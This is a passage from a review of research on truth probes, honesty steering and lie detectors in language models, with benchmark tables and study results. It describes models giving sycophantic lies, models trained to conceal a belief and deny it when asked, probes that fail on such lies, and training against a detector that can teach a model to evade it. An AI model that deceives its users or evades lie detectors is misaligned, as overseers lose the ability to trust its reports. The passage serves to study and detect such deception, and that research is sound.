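If D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the intervention raises D for false statements to 0.37, the effect is (0.37 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.77. A value of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The opposite intervention uses the same formula with true and false swapped. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-13B.

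| Training text | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

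The truth probes all classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a direction will change the model's answers. The advantage of mass-mean is less clear on LLaMA-2-70B, where the city direction scored 0.58 and 0.89 with mass-mean, compared with 0.55 and 0.99 with logistic regression.

Probes trained on merely likely text were poor at telling true from false, yet the mass-mean version moved answers almost as far towards "TRUE" as the city direction did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, but they list the effect as unexplained. This weakens the causal evidence, since an intervention on these statements cannot easily distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction. Negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would have been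 a harder test.

Their work answers the objection about negation much better than the one about common belief, which their uncontroversial statements cannot test.

### The answer depends on the layer

Whether a probe handles negation depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Probes for affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 on. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, which means they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

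They explain the change with two directions. One separates true from false statements, but its sign flips when the statements are negated. The other, more general direction separates them the same way in both cases. At layer 7, the first accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounts for more than the first. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations start out opposite, become perpendicular and finally line up.

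This explains part of the earlier conflict, because two researchers who probe different layers of the same model can reach opposite conclusions. But it does not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last, fourth-last and eighth-last of 60 layers, which are about as far from the early layers as possible. Their more varied statements, their nonlinear classifier or the older model may explain the result, but nobody has tested these one at a time.

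Probes have more trouble detecting whether a statement is true when the model must work out the answer step by step than when it can recall it. Poulis and colleagues had the model read statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57 on the five-city version. Performance also declined on arithmetic as the number of operations grew, and the truth directions for arithmetic appeared later in the model.

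Even a short instruction changes the truth direction. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the best direction in the early and middle layers almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. With the question added, probes trained on arithmetic also worked better on facts about cities, so the question seems to make some of the model's representations of correctness more similar. All four models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger models may behave differently.

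### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that models contain truth directions of many degrees of generality at once. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (valid and invalid inferences)
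- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but the same probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. To collect such lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, first without any context and then with the added information that the user had a relevant doctorate and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. The probes' AUROC on these lies was about 0.55, close to guessing. Some of these "lies" may be honest errors, since an expert's opinion is evidence and could have changed what the model believed.

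But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, about as well as the best single-dataset probe. So there is a general direction, but training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. This is less useful for lie detection than it might seem, because finding the direction required labelled examples of sycophancy. Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

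They also asked why some probes transfer and others don't. The ordinary cosine, which measures the angle between two directions, explained 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that takes into account how the activations vary explained 98%:

similarity of a and b = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how the entries of the activations vary together. The formula gives little weight to the thousands of dimensions in which activations hardly vary. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so a close link with transfer is partly to be expected.

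Some of the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They also removed directions shared by some domains, and could still find directions that classified one domain well but performed close to chance on the rest.

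Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-8B with domain-specific and general directions on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These changes were small and mostly affected the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that a probe can read this mixture even though the model doesn't use it. If so, the best direction for monitoring would be a poor one for steering. The general direction also included variation from sycophancy, which may have lowered its score on a test of plain facts.

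### Whose truth the probe reads

A model can say that the Earth orbits the sun but, when playing Aristotle, say that the sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ask whether such role-play changes what the model represents as true or only what it outputs. Their post on the study, *When Role Playing Do Models Believe What They Say*, describes comparing two sets of statements on the same topics. All the statements are now known to be false, but the historical figure being played would have believed only one set. If a truth probe scores that set higher, it is following the character's beliefs.

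In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (November 2026) reported results for models playing a European scholar living in 1500. Models from four families called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction. These results are consistent with the role changing the models' beliefs and those beliefs producing the answers, but they do not establish either.

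But removing the truth direction from the activations reduced the effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A second probe, at the position where the model gives its answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is confident about the shift but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The result is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's interventions, because adding a direction can change an answer even if the answer doesn't depend on that direction. A model could carry the same information elsewhere, in which case removing the direction would have little effect.

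A probe that tracks what a role-played character would consider true is a poor lie detector for users who need to know when an output contradicts what the model would otherwise treat as fact. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether eight published probes could detect such contradictions. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fitted the role. Their 8,916 responses came from three models, which answered both as assistants and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

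Most of the probes seemed to pass at first, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed the standard assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the character prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. For instance, when the instruction is to use square brackets, the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". The table shows the AUROC for some of the probes.

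| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
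| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first row uses the kind of data Marks and Tegmark introduced, and the second is an adaptation by von Klinski and colleagues. The last column suggests that many probes had learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions. Only one of the published probes scored above 0.5 in that column, and it ranked answers the wrong way round on the original prompts.

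The new probe is trained on simple statements and their negations, plus questions with prompts that tell the model to answer incorrectly. The labels still mark what is factually true, so in those examples the true answer goes against the instruction and is one the model is unlikely to give. The probe's perfect score on the instruction test is therefore expected, because its training data separates truth from instruction-following. Its performance on the characters is stronger evidence, because none of them appeared in training. This result shows that a model's activations can still encode the assistant's version of the facts while the model plays a character who denies them. Ghosh's probes instead tracked the character's version, so what a probe detects during role-play depends partly on its training examples.

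Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test and on two similar tests, one for the probability of the answer and one for the character's private beliefs. But its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

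## Using truth and honesty directions to make outputs honest

Marks and Tegmark used a truth direction to change a one-word label. Making free-form answers more truthful is harder, because the model has to write a whole answer that still makes sense. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried this by adding truth directions to a model's activations at every token it wrote.

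### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues changed only some of the model's attention heads, to disturb the rest of the computation as little as possible. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each add to the current token's activation.

Their labelled examples came from TruthfulQA. Pairing each of its 817 questions with the listed true and false answers gave 5,918 examples. The procedure has four steps:

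1. Run the model on each question and answer, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Fit a linear probe to each head, and rank the heads by how accurately their probes classify held-out examples. In LLaMA-7B, many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the K best heads. For each, compute the mass-mean direction θ and scale it to length 1.
4. While the model writes an answer, shift the output of each chosen head at every token.

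The shift is:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the output moves 3 units along θ. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15. Since the shift is the same at every token, a developer can store it in the model's weights, so it adds almost no computation.

TruthfulQA's main score is the share of answers that are true times the share that are informative. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 grade the answers. The table gives results for LLaMA-7B when each method could use 5% of the questions. Few-shot prompting means putting worked examples in the prompt.

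| Method | True × informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Few-shot prompting and intervention | 51.4% | 53.5% |

So a few examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention, which added only two points when combined with them. The gain was much larger for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions. Its combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, though here Li and colleagues used half of the benchmark to find the heads and directions and tested on the other half.

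The result depends on the direction of the shift. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, shifting the same heads in a random direction gave 31.2%, barely above the 30.5% without intervention. The probe's direction gave 34.8%, and the mass-mean direction gave 42.3%.

Part of the gain in truthfulness comes from the model declining to answer. The standard TruthfulQA prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and stronger interventions produce more of these replies. For Vicuna, another instruction-trained model, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. These figures imply that the share of uninformative answers rose from about 7% to about 16%.

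Other answers improved. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, LLaMA-7B originally predicted seven years of bad luck, but with the intervention it answered that the pieces will break. However, the grading can be lenient. One answer graded as true only after the intervention warns that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg.

The intervention hardly changed LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, which went from 25.7% to 25.9% in the 5% set-up. If the intervention brought out knowledge the model already had, one would expect it to help the model choose among given answers too.

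Li and colleagues also tried the same directions on three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. On Natural Questions, the model had to choose between the right answer and one plausible false answer, so guessing would score 50%. The gains are small, but they suggest that the directions aren't specific to TruthfulQA.

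### The gap between knowing and saying

Inference-time intervention assumes that a model's internal activations contain correct information that its answers don't reflect. Li and colleagues support this by showing that a probe on LLaMA-7B was 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers. But the probe only has to judge whether a given answer is true, and guessing would be right about half the time, while the model has to write the answer itself. Some of the gap may exist because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one.

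Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a fairer comparison, in which the probe and the model's output scored the same answers. Their questions asked for facts such as the author of a book or the manufacturer of a product. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

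Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and a method ranks the pair correctly if it gives the correct answer the higher score. One output-based method scores an answer by the probability that the model writes it. Another shows the model the answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "True" as the score. The internal method is a linear probe.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Matching each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. In Gemma-2-9B, the probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

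Across three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, a relative gap like that between 0.50 and 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B, and was 12.5% in a smaller test on the larger Qwen3-32B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

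Asking the model to check an answer was always the best output-based method, so some of what a model fails to write can be recovered without looking inside it. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the output-based methods were not. Gekhman and colleagues tested the probe on people and things that did not appear in the training questions, so it could not simply have memorised the answers, but it could still have learned how best to combine the available signals. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

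Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, compared classifiers trained with and without activations to measure how much the activations added. The classifier without activations used everything else available, including the prompt, the answer's text, its token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. The tests used cybersecurity questions and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

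When the models had to recall the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, activations raised AUROC by only about 0.004. The output-based classifier already scored 0.97 to 0.99, which left little room for improvement. The same invented numbers could also appear in both training and testing, so the classifier could learn which ones tend to recur. On the multiple-choice questions, which are more informative, activations raised AUROC by 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.769 to 0.808, and by 0.028 for Qwen2.5-7B.

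These results don't contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who ranked answers to a single question instead of looking for errors across many questions. But they show that how much hidden information one finds in the activations depends on how well one has used the information in the output. The premise holds in a modest form because activations contain some information about correctness that is missing from the output, but a 40-point gap between judging and writing greatly overstates how much.

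### An honesty direction from paired instructions

Inference-time intervention uses directions that separate true answers from false ones. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, instead looked for an honesty direction, in four steps:

1. Take a true statement from Azaria and Mitchell's data. Give it to the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
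2. Cut the statement off after each token in turn, and record the activation at the cut for both versions.
3. Subtract the dishonest activation from the honest one.
4. Flip the sign of every second difference, then use principal component analysis to find the axis along which the differences vary most.

Flipping matters because principal component analysis normally removes whatever all the points share. The differences (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) vary only in their second entry. After the second is flipped to (−2, 0.1), the two differences vary only in their first entry, which separates honest from dishonest.

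The dot product of a new activation with this direction is its honesty score. The scores identified the instruction in more than 90% of held-out examples. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by adding up the scores from 20 middle layers at each token and reversing the sign. In one demonstration, the model played a student who had thrown out the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade of D−. The detector responded strongly when the student claimed a B+. It also responded when the student answered honestly but mentioned the temptation to "say that I did better", so it partly detects the topic of lying. Zou and colleagues gave such examples but left a full evaluation to later work.

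Another problem with paired instructions is that the model lies because it was told to, whereas the lies that matter most for safety are those nobody requested. In Zou and colleagues' pairs, the statement is true both times and only the instruction differs. The resulting direction could therefore represent which instruction the model is following rather than a decision to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues later found this kind of confusion in many probes.

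Zou and colleagues tested reading and control on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. For reading, they used a truth direction to pick the best answer without changing the model. For control, they changed the model's activations to make it more honest, then scored it in the standard way, which takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. The table shows accuracy for two LLaMA-2 chat models, with ranges covering three sources of example data.

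| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading: ask the model how true each answer is | 32.2% | 50.3% |
| Reading: truth direction | 55.0–58.9% | 49.6–54.2% |
| Control: one fixed honesty direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Control: new direction for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Control: small trained changes to the weights | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The method that computes a new direction for each input runs the model with the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", then adds the difference between the activations. It takes more than three times as much computation. It produced the best result, a gain of 18 points, while the fixed direction gained only 3 to 7. The 18-point gain is therefore not evidence that one honesty direction controls the model's answers.

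Zou and colleagues conclude from the gap between reading and standard scoring that models knowingly give false answers. But for the 13B model, most of the gap closed when the model was asked how true each answer was. Standard scoring measures which answer the model is most likely to write, and that answer can be a popular misconception without any intent to deceive.

### Later honesty steering

Steering has improved since then, partly through better example pairs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play an assistant that had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user then asked about the mistake. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report the truth or to deflect. Unlike Zou and colleagues, they recorded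 activations from the model's own replies, so the dishonest replies actually hid something. They fitted a linear probe to 50 such scenarios and steered with its direction.

Adding the same vector at every token also changes tokens that were already honest. Herbster and colleagues therefore propose two selective methods. Let v be the honesty direction, scaled to length 1, ρ an activation's dot product with v, and m the probe's boundary between dishonest and honest. Both methods leave the activation alone if ρ is above m. Below m, they change it as follows:

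- Target steering adds (s − ρ)v, which moves every dishonest token to the same honest score s.
- Mirror steering adds 2α(m − ρ)v, where α sets the strength.

With m = 0 and α = 1, mirror steering moves a score of −3 to 3, but a score of −0.1 only to 0.1. With s = 4, target steering moves both scores to 4.

The main test was MASK, a benchmark that records a model's answer to a neutral question and then pressures the model to say something else. Ren and colleagues, who created it, had found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The table shows Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on MASK. The last column comes from a separate test of general usefulness, in which a judge compared the steered model's replies with the unsteered model's, so 50% means no loss.

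| Steering | Honesty on MASK | Replies preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | – |
| Same vector at every token | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Target | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | about 42% |

The most honest version was thus a much worse assistant. Activations for ordinary tasks often lay near the boundary or on its dishonest side, and target steering unnecessarily moved them a long way. Mirror steering scored about six points lower on honesty but kept most of the usefulness.

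These example pairs still rely on instructions to lie, so the direction could again reflect obedience. A test with the game Among Us partly addresses this concern. Hidden impostors have to deceive the other players to win, but no prompt tells them which lies to tell. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. Some of the increase may have come from the impostors playing worse, though this is less likely with mirror steering.

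Two evaluations that Herbster and colleagues cite were less favourable to steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting steered two small Gemma models best, followed by fine-tuning and then methods that work on activations. It covers concepts in general, not honesty. Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (November 2025) did test honesty. Herbster and colleagues report that steering reduced lying by only about 15% in that evaluation, and that fine-tuning worked better. Their own best method reduced lying by about 60% on MASK. They attribute the larger reduction to better example pairs and a search through all the layers, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

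Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut Wu and colleagues. They studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they used labelled data to choose the features, steering worked almost as well as the benchmark's fine-tuning method. Some of the poor early results therefore came from poorly chosen directions. None of this shows that steering makes a model more honest than a good prompt would.

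### Testing lie detectors

A developer can also leave the activations unchanged and use them to flag lies. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a test of this idea on a wide range of models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, developed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, learns from honest and deceptive instructions and averages its scores over the reply.
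- The did-you-lie probe uses the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- The reasoning judge is another language model, which reads the reasoning the first model wrote before replying, as well as the reply.

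To study prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with prompts that encouraged honesty or lying. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Some of the prompts involve role-play, so not every false answer is clearly a lie.

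Lies that a model learns in training are closer to the real danger, but it's harder to establish that they are lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green may now represent that as true. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something that still appeared in their written reasoning. One model treated the user as a woman, choosing feminine word forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table compares how well these lies were detected with how well prompted lies were detected in the original models, before this training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest replies classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

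| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test favored it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Training explains only part of the drop. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were still close to chance when Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the lies about gender, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline. Part of the Apollo probe's problem was its threshold. Its AUROC on trained lies was 0.75, so it still usually ranked lies above honest replies, even though its yes-or-no classifications were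 nearly useless.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful as one auditing tool among several.

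Like probes, fine-tuned lie detectors can fail to transfer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training on one case of a model denying an ability helped with another such case, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The models had apparently learned the surface form of each type of lie. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them.

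More varied data may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more complex probes on 163,016 transcripts and found them highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed.

Developers could also use a detector during training to penalise lies, but *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that this can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.
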